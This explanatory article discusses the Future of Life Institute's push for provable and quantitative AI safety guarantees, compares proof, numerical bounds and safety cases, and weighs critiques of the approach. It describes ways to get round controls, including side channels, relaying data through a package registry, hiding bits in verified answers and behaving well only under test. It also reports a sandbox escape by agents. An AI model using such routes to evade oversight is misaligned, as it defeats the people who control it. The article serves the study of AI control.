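# The Future of Life Institute's campaign for quantitative and provable AI safety guarantees

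## The Future of Life Institute and three standards of safety evidence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit organisation that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023, FLI and a loose group of allied researchers have demanded that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, prove their systems safe or show that the risk is below a stated number before building or releasing them. Their main concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. They most fear loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

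Supporters of the demand use "prove" in at least three senses, sometimes within one speech. Whether developers could meet the demand depends a lot on which sense the speaker means.

### The institute and its allies

Five people founded FLI in 2014: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna, and Meia Chita-Tegmark of Tufts University. Tallinn had also helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, England. The Centre's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) quoted FLI's mission, which did not mention regulation: "To catalyze and support research and initiatives for safeguarding life", along with optimistic visions of the future.

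The board still consists of the same five people. The Future of Life Institute's *Our people* page lists Aguirre as President and CEO and Tegmark as Founder and Chair. Tegmark's change of title is recent. In December 2025, FLI's communications director, Ben Cumming, still called him the institute's president in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025).

FLI is an advocate in this debate. It lobbies in the United States and the European Union, organised the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and launched a multimillion-dollar American campaign for AI safety rules in February 2026. Tegmark is also a professor at MIT. According to FLI's *Max Tegmark* page, his most recent safety research concerns "guaranteed safe AI" and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining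 its internal parts. He therefore asks governments to require safety guarantees and also does the research that would make them feasible. There is nothing improper in that, but anyone reading his policy proposals or his experiments should know that he does both.

Elon Musk gave the seed money for FLI's first grant programme, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency platform, made a much larger gift, part of which serves as an endowment. FLI now refuses money from Big Tech, governments and any company trying to build AGI, including Musk's. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants and $5.8 million on media and outreach. Its limited fundraising covered part of this spending, and the endowment covered the rest. Ergin, in *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Concerns Over FLI's Shift In Strategy*,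 put Buterin's gift at $500 million and reported that he disagrees with FLI's recent focus on political action and regulation and thinks open-source defensive technology is a better answer to global risks. Buterin has no role in FLI's decisions, according to the institute.

The demand has support well outside FLI. Probably its fullest technical statement is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a paper by seventeen researchers. It argues that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their systems are safe, with evidence good enough to justify high confidence. The lead author, David Dalrymple, worked at ARIA, a British public research funder. His co-authors include Tegmark, Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute in Quebec, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research, who had written a 2023 paper on provably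 safe systems with Tegmark. Another co-author, Christian Szegedy, listed Musk's company x.AI as his affiliation. Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple trace the paper to the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park, where they realised how similar their research agendas were.

### Three meanings of "prove"

Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk to other researchers, rejected proof in the "weak sense of persuading some judge". He wanted harm to be impossible under the laws of physics. By the end of the talk he was proposing a far weaker condition, that AGI should be illegal "without quantitative safety bounds at least". Russell, in the statement that Cumming published, also asked for "proof", but he wanted the companies to prove that the annual risk of losing control was no higher than one in a hundred million. The Statement on Superintelligence, an FLI project of October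 2025, asked for a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Scientists could reach that consensus without proving a theorem or putting a number on the risk.

The three requests correspond to three standards of evidence:

- **Provable safety**: a mathematical proof that a system, as modelled, meets a stated requirement.
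- **Quantitative safety guarantee**: a justified upper bound on the probability of a defined harm over a defined period or amount of use.
- **Demonstrated safety**: evidence from tests, audits and argument that satisfies a reviewer, without a proof or a numerical bound.

The three standards differ even for one modest requirement. Suppose a company runs an AI agent, a language model that can read files, run code and send requests over a network. The agent makes 10,000 requests a day and must never send data outside the company's network.

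### Proving that the agent cannot leak

A proof starts from a *specification*, the precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Let $N$ be the set of addresses inside the company's network. One natural specification covers every possible input $w$ and every time step $t$:

$$\forall w\ \forall t:\quad \text{if the system sends a message at step } t,\ \text{its destination is in } N.$$

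*Formal verification* means checking by mathematical proof, usually with software, that a program meets its specification. Nobody can yet do this for the behaviour of a large language model. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. Engineers would therefore leave the model unverified and put a small gateway program between it and the network. The gateway reads the destination of each outgoing message and drops the message if the address is not in $N$. The proof is by induction. No forbidden message has left at the start, and no step the gateway can take lets one out, so none ever leaves. The proof treats the language model only as a source of arbitrary requests, so it holds even if the model is confused, malicious or brilliant. *Containment Verification* (2026) takes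 this kind of approach, with guarantees that do not depend on whether the model's aims match those of its developers.

Why not just attack the gateway for a year and see whether anything gets out? Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, answer with a piece of logic. Write $\text{Viol}(P,w)$ for "program $P$ breaks the rule on $w$", where $w$ is an input together with a number of steps. Anyone can check a single case by running it. The claim that $P$ is unsafe is then

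$$\exists w\ \text{Viol}(P,w),$$

which logicians call a $\Sigma_1$ statement, and one working exploit establishes it. The claim that $P$ is safe is

$$\forall w\ \neg\text{Viol}(P,w),$$

a $\Pi_1$ statement, and no finite list of failed attacks establishes it. Better attackers do not change this. Kang and Kim consider any computable search that tries a limited number of candidate exploits and then reports that none exists. Because no procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe, such a search will give the wrong answer on infinitely many unsafe programs, however cleverly it orders its attempts.

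This result concerns programs in general, so it does not rule out writing a particular gateway simple enough to prove correct. Kang and Kim also define assurance as all or nothing, depending on whether a derivation is available. Someone willing to accept a one-in-a-million chance of failure can therefore agree with their whole argument and still prefer to rely on testing.

The asymmetry shows why it matters who has the burden of proof. If a regulator has to prove that an agent is dangerous, one exploit is enough, but the agent stays in service when nobody has found one. If the developer has to prove that the agent is safe, it stays switched off even when nobody has found an exploit. FLI and its allies want the developer to have the burden of proof.

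The weak point of a safety proof is the gap between the mathematical model and the real system. The Singapore document describes formal verification as giving a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions", and the proof for the agent rests on many assumptions. *Containment Verification* establishes safety not for the running Python program but for a mathematical state machine, which leaves out concurrency, timing, side channels and hardware behaviour. A side channel is any route by which information escapes without an official message, such as a pattern in the computer's power use. If the agent can signal this way, it can leak data even though the theorem is true.

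The specification can also fail. In July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped an evaluation environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Kang and Kim, the agents escaped through the package registry, a server that supplies software components and the only part of the environment with limited internet access. Suppose the company in the example has such a registry, with an address in $N$. The agent sends a file to the registry and the registry passes it on, so the agent's system never sends a message to a forbidden address. Preventing this requires extending the specification to every machine that can relay data, and modelling all of them.

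A checker could refute a proof by finding an invalid step, though this is rare with purpose-built software. More likely, someone would find a leak in the real network. The mathematics would still be valid, but the leak would show that the company's network differs from the one in the theorem. A regulator would therefore have to do more than run the proof through a checker, which is the easy part (Tegmark mentions a checker that takes 350 lines of Python). It would also have to approve the specification, confirm that the installed software and network settings match the model, and repeat this work after every update.

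### Putting a number on the leak

Under the quantitative standard the developer submits something of the form

$$P(\text{at least one leak in a year} \mid M)\ \le\ p,$$

where $M$ is a probability model: a description of what requests the agent makes, how the gateway can fail and how often. A regulator compares $p$ with a *risk threshold*, a limit stated as the likelihood and severity of harm. "No more than a 1% chance per year of leaking a customer's records" would be one.

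The period matters because small risks add up over many requests. At 10,000 requests a day, the agent makes 3.65 million requests a year. If each carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak within the year is about 97%.

Testing can supply a bound of this sort, but a tight bound requires many trials. After $n$ independent trials without a leak, the rate per request is below roughly $3/n$ with 95% confidence. A million clean trials therefore give an upper bound of three leaks per million requests, or about eleven a year. To get under the 1% annual threshold, the company would need around 1.1 billion clean trials. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example, in which a self-driving car covers a million miles without intervention and one concludes that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. "Probably" overstates the evidence,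 since a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure.

There is also a way to get a number out of a proof. Suppose engineers have proved the gateway correct relative to their model, and the model itself is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that over $n$ steps the real system then satisfies the specification with probability at least

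$$(1-\epsilon)^n .$$

For the agent, $\epsilon = 10^{-9}$ gives 99.6% over a year, which would pass. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the figure falls to 2.6%. The theorem is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from $\epsilon$, which has not been proved and must be estimated.

The risk of failure is hardest to estimate in the situation FLI worries about, where a capable agent has a reason to get data out. A bound from testing assumes that the tests resemble real use. Unlike a hardware fault, such an agent might search for the one request on which the model of the network is wrong, and its requests would then not be a random sample. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that empirical bounds have trouble ruling out a system that recognises a test and behaves well only while it lasts. They also acknowledge that these bounds have trouble with long periods, because the use of powerful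 AI itself changes the conditions. They propose writing the uncertainty into an explicit model of the world, which others can inspect. This is sensible, though the model's assumptions could still be wrong after inspection.

A single leak does not refute a 1% bound, but a run of leaks does. If 200 companies each held a 1% annual guarantee, a regulator should expect at most two leaks a year among them. Ten would be so improbable (less than one chance in 20,000, if the companies fail independently) that the guarantees could hardly be right. Russell's bound of one in a hundred million per year cannot be tested this way. Supporting it by experience alone would take some 300 million system-years without a loss of control, and a single failure could be irreversible. Anyone who wanted to refute or defend such a bound would have to argue about its assumptions.

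That argument is also the main means of enforcement. The developer files the calculation with its premises, and the regulator challenges the premises. Dalrymple and colleagues say this helps democratic oversight, because in industries that use probabilistic safety assessment, developers must state every assumption and outsiders can reject those they find unacceptable. Mandatory reports of leaks would then provide a check on the figure after release, at least for harms common enough to count.

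### Convincing a reviewer

Most of what frontier developers now submit about safety falls under the demonstrated standard. Its most organised form is the *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. For the agent, the developer might claim that the gateway is the only route out, that it blocks forbidden addresses, and that staff would notice a leak and cut the connection within a minute. It would support these claims with a network audit, a report from a red team (people hired to attack the system), logs from three months of trial use, and the record of a drill.

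Nothing in the file shows whether this evidence is enough. One reviewer may accept three months of logs, while another may want a year or ask why nobody audited the registry, and neither has made a mistake in logic. This standard therefore needs someone to judge sufficiency, and a good deal depends on who the judge is, what access they have and who pays. The developer still carries the burden of proof if the rule is "no approval, no release". If the developer reviews its own case, the burden in practice passes to whoever finds the fault later.

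The assumptions are that the testers looked in the right places and that real use will resemble the trial. Both assumptions have failed in public. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. The escape of July 2026 is closer to the example. According to Kang and Kim, OpenAI reported that it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents got out by chaining several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A careful reviewer could well have approved the sandbox the week before.

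One counterexample refutes the claim that the agent never leaks, but it may not refute the safety case, because a reviewer judging whether the agent is "safe enough" can call the leak minor, order a repair and renew the approval. That flexibility makes demonstrated safety easy to abuse, but it also lets the standard cover things that nobody knows how to formalise, such as whether an employee would plug the agent's machine into the wrong socket. To enforce the standard, a regulator needs the power to refuse approval, inspectors who can run their own tests, and criteria set in advance.

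Developers and regulators often fill in that last item with a *capability threshold*, a limit defined by what a model can do and used as a stand-in for risk. A rule might require the company to disconnect the agent from any machine with an internet link once the agent can find and exploit unknown software flaws without help. Dalrymple and colleagues use Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, introduced in 2023, which sort models this way. Level 3, for instance, covers systems that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools such as search engines, or that show low-level autonomous abilities. Much of the appeal is that evaluators can measure a capability without a probability model. A capability threshold can settle when the stricter duty begins, but it doesn't measure how likely a leak is once the safeguards are in place.

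### Why the standards are not steps on one ladder

There is some basis for ranking the three standards, with proof first, a number second and a reviewer's judgement third. Dalrymple and colleagues place methods of verification on a scale from 0 to 10, where ad hoc testing scores 1 and a sound bound on the probability of failure scores 9. A proof is the case in which that bound equals zero, relative to the model of the world. They regard only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees.

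But they also rate the specification (0 to 7) and the model of the world (0 to 5), and a system can score high on one scale and low on another. The gateway proof would reach 9 for verification but only about 3 for its specification, the level for hand-written rules about limited properties. The top of the specification scale is a complete encoding of everything humans might want in every context, which nobody knows how to write.

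The gap has practical consequences. The total risk from the agent satisfies

$$P(\text{any harm})\ \le\ P(\text{leak through the gateway}) + P(\text{every other harm}),$$

and the proof sets the first term on the right to zero, as far as the model is accurate. It leaves the second term with no bound at all. An agent that provably never sends a message outside $N$ can delete the company's backups, give a customer dangerous medical advice, or persuade an employee to carry a hard drive home. Tegmark's idea of making harm physically impossible would have to cover all of these, and each would need its own specification and its own model, including in the last case a model of the employee. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people as able to do anything within a set of possible behaviours, which avoids having to predict them. If the set includes taking the drive home, the proof won't go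 through, and if it leaves that out, the guarantee depends on a guess about staff.

Numbers can also look strict without being justified. Suppose the company files a figure of 0.4% a year for leaks of every kind, but the $\epsilon$ used to calculate it is the average of five engineers' guesses. An auditor who had traced every cable and found the registry's internet connection would have given the regulator better evidence, even in a report without any numbers. Russell makes a related complaint about the heads of AI companies, who in his account admit that the risk of losing control might be one in ten, one in five or even one in three and "can neither justify nor improve those numbers". He is right that an unjustified estimate is not a bound, and a developer who claimed a risk of one in a hundred million would have to justify that figure too.

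Real submissions would probably mix all three standards. A safety case for the agent could contain the gateway proof, a failure rate for the hardware and a reviewer's opinion about the staff. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a portfolio that includes ordinary testing, and they expect narrow successes, such as verified sensors or remote kill switches, to be useful even if the ambitious version of their programme fails. The requirement is difficult to write into law. If a statute required only "a proof of safety", regulators might have to accept the gateway theorem. Requiring a proof that covered every harm would, with present methods, amount to a ban.

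## The 2023 proposal to allow only AI that is proved safe

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call for the strictest form of provable safety. They want powerful computer chips everywhere to run only programs that come with a proof of safety, so that nobody could deploy an AGI without one. In the subtitle, they call this "the only path to controllable AGI". They describe the paper as a manifesto, which is fair, since it reports no experiments and combines existing ideas from computer security with a forecast that AI will soon automate the difficult parts.

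### The argument from a smarter adversary

AI companies make their models safer partly by training them on human preferences, which makes bad behaviour rarer but doesn't eliminate it. Tegmark and Omohundro think this is valuable but not enough. Someone looking for rare failures will find them more often, and they expect every AGI to be as good at breaking into systems as the best human hackers. Careful companies can't solve the problem alone, because outsiders can modify open models. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an anonymous hacker who turned an open chatbot into "Chaos-GPT" and gave it the goal of destroying humanity.

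Tegmark and Omohundro look to mathematics for a limit that holds however intelligent the opponent is. No system can prove a false statement or do something provably impossible. They think that where no proof of safety exists, malicious AGIs will very likely find the vulnerability and use it.

In his December 2023 talk, Tegmark contrasted persuading a judge with making harm physically impossible, because he and Omohundro expect AGIs to target any safeguard that depends on a person's approval, using persuasion, bribery or blackmail. A physical safeguard can't be manipulated in these ways, but people would still have to decide what it checks. In their paper, they compare their policy to drug approval, where a company convinces government experts that its product meets a standard, except that for AI the enforcement would be automatic. An AGI could still manipulate whoever writes the standard.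 Tegmark and Omohundro see some of this danger, since they worry that the first company to build superintelligence might capture its government.

### Code, chips and contracts

The plan starts with *proof-carrying code*, software that can supply, on demand, a proof that running it will satisfy certain formal specifications. George Necula proposed the idea in a 1998 thesis for much narrower purposes, such as type safety (ensuring that a program never mistakes one kind of data for another). Tegmark and Omohundro think AI can take the idea much further, because machine learning can discover proofs too complex for people to create.

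Proof-carrying code offers no protection if the computer can also run ordinary code. The proposal therefore includes *provably compliant hardware*, devices that provably meet formal specifications. Examples are a lock that opens only for the correct key, a plane that will not fly into a building, and a GPU (the kind of chip that trains and runs AI models) that runs only proof-carrying code.

A *provable contract* is secure hardware that checks an action against a formal specification before the action can happen. It extends the idea of blockchain "smart contracts", which carry out a transaction automatically when its conditions are met, to drones, robots and laboratory machines. A *provable meta-contract* controls how people create and change other contracts, for instance by fixing a voting procedure. *Provably compliant system* is the umbrella term for all of these, and it covers social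 arrangements as well as machines.

Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate the layers of protection with a terrorist group that uses an AGI to design a virus, has a laboratory synthesise the DNA, and spreads the result with drones. Under their proposal, the GPU would not run the design program without a safety certificate, the synthesis machine would not make the DNA without a proof of safety, and the drones would not take off without one. If the terrorists tried to rewrite the synthesis machine's contract, the meta-contract would block the change.

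Each protection depends on the one beneath it, and all of them depend on the hardware. The paper compares the guarantees to laws of physics, since a program can no more break the rules of its chip than people can build a perpetual motion machine. The comparison holds only for chips that have the rules built in and that nobody has tampered with. The guarantees would not constrain a terrorist with a warehouse of old GPUs. The paper therefore calls for global industry standards, starting with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, followed by GPUs, the factories that make them and their supply chains.

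### Why an untrusted AI may write the proof

People are too slow to write all this code and prove its properties. The proposal cites seL4, an operating-system kernel that its developers proved correct with "gargantuan effort". It divides the work into four tasks: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, generating code that meets it, and proving that the code does. People would keep control of the specification, with help from AI, and AI would do the rest. Because a proof can be easy to check even when it is very hard to find, people could check the AI's proofs even though the AI itself may be untrustworthy.

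Suppose a dangerous valve must never open, but it will open if a counter reaches exactly 999,999. An untrusted AI supplies the program that updates the counter. The counter starts at 1, and at each step the program adds 3, subtracts 3 or multiplies by 4, depending on its input. There are about 3.5 billion possible runs of just twenty steps, and a run can go on forever, so testing cannot show that the valve will always stay shut.

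The AI sends a proof along with the program. It claims that the counter always has the form $3k+1$ for some whole number $k$, and the checker has to confirm five small sums:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{start:}\quad & 1 = 3\cdot 0+1\\
\text{add 3:}\quad & (3k+1)+3 = 3(k+1)+1\\
\text{subtract 3:}\quad & (3k+1)-3 = 3(k-1)+1\\
\text{multiply by 4:}\quad & 4(3k+1) = 3(4k+1)+1\\
\text{forbidden value:}\quad & 999{,}999 = 3\cdot 333{,}333+0
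\end{aligned}
$$

The counter never reaches the forbidden number because the claim is true at the start, every operation keeps it true, and the forbidden number doesn't have the required form. Thinking of remainders after division by 3 took a little insight, but checking the proof takes only arithmetic. If the AI had included an instruction to add 2, the result would be $3k+3$, which doesn't have the required form, and the checker would reject the program whether the AI was malicious or careless.

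Real proofs are far longer, but the checker can stay small. Tegmark and Omohundro cite the short Python checker mentioned earlier, which is written for the formal language Metamath. Its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof, but the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially, so they hope AI will learn to split a proof into parts. If each half requires a search through $2^{20}$ candidates, finding the halves separately takes about two million attempts, while finding the whole at once takes about a trillion. People need to understand the specification and the checker, which the AI is not allowed to write, but they don't need to understand the finished proof.

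The valve example also shows what a checker can miss. The theorem is about whole numbers, but many computers would store the counter in 32 bits and go back to 0 at $2^{32}$. Multiplying by 4 sixteen times takes the counter from 1 to exactly $2^{32}$, which is stored as 0. Adding 3 another 333,333 times then opens the valve. Every line of the proof is correct, but the proof uses the wrong model of the computer. If the model had included 32-bit arithmetic, the checker would have rejected the proof.

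### Thirteen open problems

Tegmark and Omohundro list thirteen research problems that must be solved before the plan can be carried out. Several concern software, including how to fully automate verification, how to build a large public collection of programs with specifications and proofs, and how to prove that a program involving chance keeps the probability of a bad outcome below a limit. Another is how to extend formal verification to quantum computing.

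Two more of the proposal's recommendations concern mechanistic interpretability: automating the extraction of algorithms from neural networks, and building test problems with known answers. For example, one might train a network on unsorted and sorted lists and ask a research team to recover whatever sorting algorithm the network learned. Tegmark reported a first toy case in his talk, a small network that had learned to add binary numbers.

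The physical problems look harder. Devices need sensors that an attacker cannot fool and a way to detect tampering, ideally with a proof that they will detect every physically possible attack. A device might then erase its cryptographic keys, or even destroy dangerous biological material, when someone opens the case. The paper notes that an attacker who only wants to cause disruption could trigger this self-destruction. It also cites a chip with a hidden capacitor that opens a back door once a rare instruction has charged it. Verifying the software would not reveal such a flaw, so the paper calls for hardware that inspectors can examine. Other problems include designing networks of contracts that survive attacks, developing a formal framework for physical devices, and creating "provably compliant governance", which would give companies and governments the right incentives.

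The last problem is to develop useful applications. One is an AI that stops working after a set date or outside a set area. Another is a chip that needs a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, so that a regulator could slow or stop an AI system by withholding them. Tegmark and Omohundro first heard this idea from Anthony Aguirre. Neither application requires a definition of harm, so this problem is easier than most of the others on the list.

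### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In May 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues generalized the approach as "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts. The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, and outsiders can audit this certificate.

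The definition sets three conditions. The specification should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must supply a quantitative guarantee. The world model should cover all future effects of the system that are relevant to the specification, and err on the side of caution where feasible. This last condition is probably the most demanding.

That guarantee may be a proof or a sound probability bound. If neither is available, the definition allows an estimate of such a bound, as long as the estimate approaches a correct value as the computation continues. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that nobody can fully trust the estimate at any given moment, because the computation may have missed some ways of failing. A regulator who has to decide before the computation converges therefore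 has no firm bound.

Critics have sometimes overlooked this move away from certainty. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, interpreted the advocates as promising a failure rate of 0% for complex AI systems in the physical world. Martinez Suñe replied that the specification may itself contain probabilities of harm, so the approach does not rely on a 0% rate. That is true of the 2024 paper, but Dickson's reading fits the 2023 paper better, since the earlier paper promises to help anyone who wants to be sure that an AGI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons".

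The 2024 paper also asks world models to handle two sorts of uncertainty. Sometimes engineers can put a probability on an event, and sometimes they can't (economists call the second case Knightian uncertainty). A simple way to deal with both is to collect every description of the world that might be right into a set $W$ and require

$$\max_{w\in W} P_w(\text{harm})\ \le\ p .$$

If the true description is in $W$, the real probability of harm is at most $p$, even though nobody knows which description is true. Ammann calls such a model a sound over-approximation, meaning that it can be imprecise as long as it is not wrong. For example, a model that only places a temperature below 50 degrees is precise enough if the danger starts at 60. It is difficult to make $W$ large enough to include the true description but small enough that the AI can still do anything useful.

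### Can a model of the physical world be good enough?

Dickson doubts that anyone can prove an AI system safe. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules, so a proof covers at best a rough approximation of the world for a short time. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software was free of design errors, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a defective transistor would not crash the computer. He adds that even a perfect model would need detailed data about the starting conditions, and scientists are nowhere near having such data for something like a human body.

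An older version of the doubt appears in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who feared that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". Omohundro answers that known physics already describes everything at everyday energies, well away from black holes, and that designers should be able to update their systems when they learn more. Ammann instead limits the claim, writing that the approach is for AI systems that are not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone.

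In response to the broader objection, Ammann agrees that the guarantees hold only for a model, and relies on over-approximation to make the model safe to use. A bound on a quantity doesn't need complete starting data. She also gives the example of a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, whose engineers simulated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. This crude abstraction was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. The example is awkward for her purpose because a guarantee needs a certified error bound, and she concedes that the abstraction has none.

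Her second line of defence is a monitor that compares predictions with observations and switches to a more cautious policy when they diverge. In one such arrangement, an advanced AI controls the system while a simpler backup controller stands by. The verifier checks only that the system will stay, over the next couple of steps, in a condition from which the backup can restore safety, so it doesn't need to show that the AI will be safe for ever. If the check fails, the backup takes over. This makes guarantees over short periods much more useful than Dickson suggests, at least for a machine with a safe fallback. A power grid may have one, but the backup couldn't control an AI that had already copied itself to outside computers.

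A commenter on Ammann's post called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible. The commenter liked monitoring but thought it would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. That seems mistaken, because a guarantee that depends on a model is a good reason to watch for signs that the model is wrong. The objection to over-approximations is harder to answer, and the dispute will probably continue until someone produces a non-trivial example.

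Omohundro points out that bridges can last for centuries even though engineers design them with approximate models. He wants AI systems to produce proofs that their designs follow the engineering rules. But the rules work because engineers want the bridge to stand, and a malicious designer could look for a bridge that satisfied every rule and still collapsed. Omohundro accepts that current engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful AI adversaries and concludes that the models must improve.

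This objection is much weaker for software, because a computer follows rules that people chose, and engineers can include details such as 32-bit arithmetic in the model. Modeling is harder for physical devices and hardest for an AGI acting freely in the world, where the model would have to include almost everything.

### Who can specify harm?

Dickson also disputes that DNA synthesis machines could be proved to make nothing dangerous. He argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating the virus together with a whole human body for years. He contrasts this with a 2022 simulation that covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, said in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

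Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark never meant a machine to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would make only those. Engineers could plausibly specify and check that restriction. But it is much weaker than what the 2023 paper seemed to offer, which was a design AI that would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans". Under Omohundro's reply, people judge which sequences are safe, and the proof ensures that the machine keeps to their list.

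Ammann defends a more ambitious version. She argues that one could guarantee that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a body, by pairing each protein the virus encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells and modeling whether the two could let the virus in. She accepts that the test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, and she says that it is beyond current capabilities. The test also covers only one kind of harm. A sequence could pass and still be dangerous if someone inserted it into human cells by gene editing, one of the routes Dickson mentions.

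Some safety requirements are hard to specify even in software. Tegmark and Omohundro rightly say that it is easy to specify that nobody enters a company's server without valid credentials. It is harder to show that the company's own program will never damage anyone else's server, because a sequence of ordinary-looking requests may set off an unknown bug somewhere on the internet. The specification would have to describe those other systems, including the bugs that nobody has found.

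The gap is even wider for AGI. Ammann says the approach is meant for AI that may be able to model and exploit human psychology. Another commenter on her post asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Ammann doesn't try to do either in the post. She proposes to contain such an AI and let people use only answers that have passed the verifier. She also says the method is a poor fit for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. The proposal therefore leaves out chatbots, the form in which most people use AI.

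### Networks too large to verify

Hatfield-Dodds says a verifier could not examine the AI itself, because even a small model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Simplifying the arithmetic by treating numbers as exact doesn't help, because computers round them and the proof may not apply to the rounded numbers.

The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that the inner workings of language models looked "far too messy" for easy verification. They expected that a neural network would learn a task and AI would then rewrite what it had learned as ordinary code, so the powerful programs people deploy would generally not be neural networks. They expected no loss of performance because they thought neural networks were special in how they learn, not in how they run. Hatfield-Dodds thinks explicit software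 will not match machine learning at the things machine learning does best. As of 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro had argued that their approach would work for a system as broad as a language model but had not demonstrated it.

The alternative is to leave the network unverified, as in the gateway example, and check its output. Omohundro now stresses a version in which the network must supply a proof with each proposed action, and a simple "gatekeeper" program blocks any action whose proof fails. This approach depends on whether people can specify the actions.

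A clever AI might still hide a message in an answer that passes the check. If 1,024 programs satisfy the specification, the choice among them can carry ten bits of information. Ammann would require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give the answer or decline, so it could convey at most one bit. That works for some mathematical and engineering problems, but most useful work has many acceptable answers, and for these she suggests limiting the amount of hidden information.

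Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even if companies confined AI to producing verified tools, someone would soon ask the tool which action to take next and connect its answers to a robot. He says only a trivial loop of code separates a tool from an agent. Omohundro responds that people don't need AI with goals of its own, because a system that only accepts formal problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve anything they want solved. But he also worries that models small enough to run on a phone may become dangerous, and that nothing would make their owners use a gatekeeper. He therefore proposes securing the infrastructure that a rogue AI would attack, which would again require verified hardware nearly everywhere.

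Dickson asks how a buyer of that hardware can know that the machine they receive matches the one in the proof, with no hidden back door or manufacturing defect. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant chips, but acknowledges that this requires trusting the chips. Software is easier to verify because users can check the exact code before running it, but someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot see what code it is running.

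### Is it the only path?

Tegmark and Omohundro justify the word "only" with Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that if something is true in every model of a set of axioms, then the axioms prove it. So if the axioms describing a system do not prove that it is safe, the system is unsafe in at least one situation consistent with the axioms. Since a computer has only finitely many states, they conclude that there must be a way to violate the safety property, and that a powerful AGI may well find it.

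This argument is valid for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely. The lack of a known proof is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a system is unsafe or has a particular flaw. A proof may exist and be too long for anyone to find. One kilobyte of memory already has $2^{8192}$ possible states, so a company that has searched for a proof without success has learned little about whether one exists. If the axioms leave out facts about the real system, the unsafe situation they allow may never arise.

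"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" allows that infrastructure could be provably safe without anyone writing the proof down, but objects that people would then have to act on evidence, which an adversary can manufacture. By the end, the paper claims only that its vision "may be the only guaranteed solution". This is much easier to defend, partly because it is close to true by definition. Other methods might still keep people safe without guaranteeing it.

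Few of the other participants defend the stronger claim. Hatfield-Dodds supports a portfolio of methods and would rather people study specific threats than argue about whether a world model is accurate. Ammann calls guaranteed safe AI a critical part of a portfolio but says it does not solve all of AI risk. Omohundro has changed his position least, and still maintains that any approach effective against powerful AI must use formal methods.

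The timing is also in dispute. Dickson accepts that AI will help to find proofs but doubts that it will help enough with models and specifications before it becomes dangerous. Tegmark and Omohundro concede a version of this worry, that an AI able to turn all its own knowledge into code might have to be an AGI already. They hope to avoid the problem by having a second AI study the first. Ammann expects more modest assistants that suggest parts of a model and search for counterexamples, with people auditing the result. As evidence of progress, she notes that the success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, rose from 26% to 63% within a year. This supports her view that AI will help with proofs, which Dickson already accepts, but it is little evidence that AI will help with world models.

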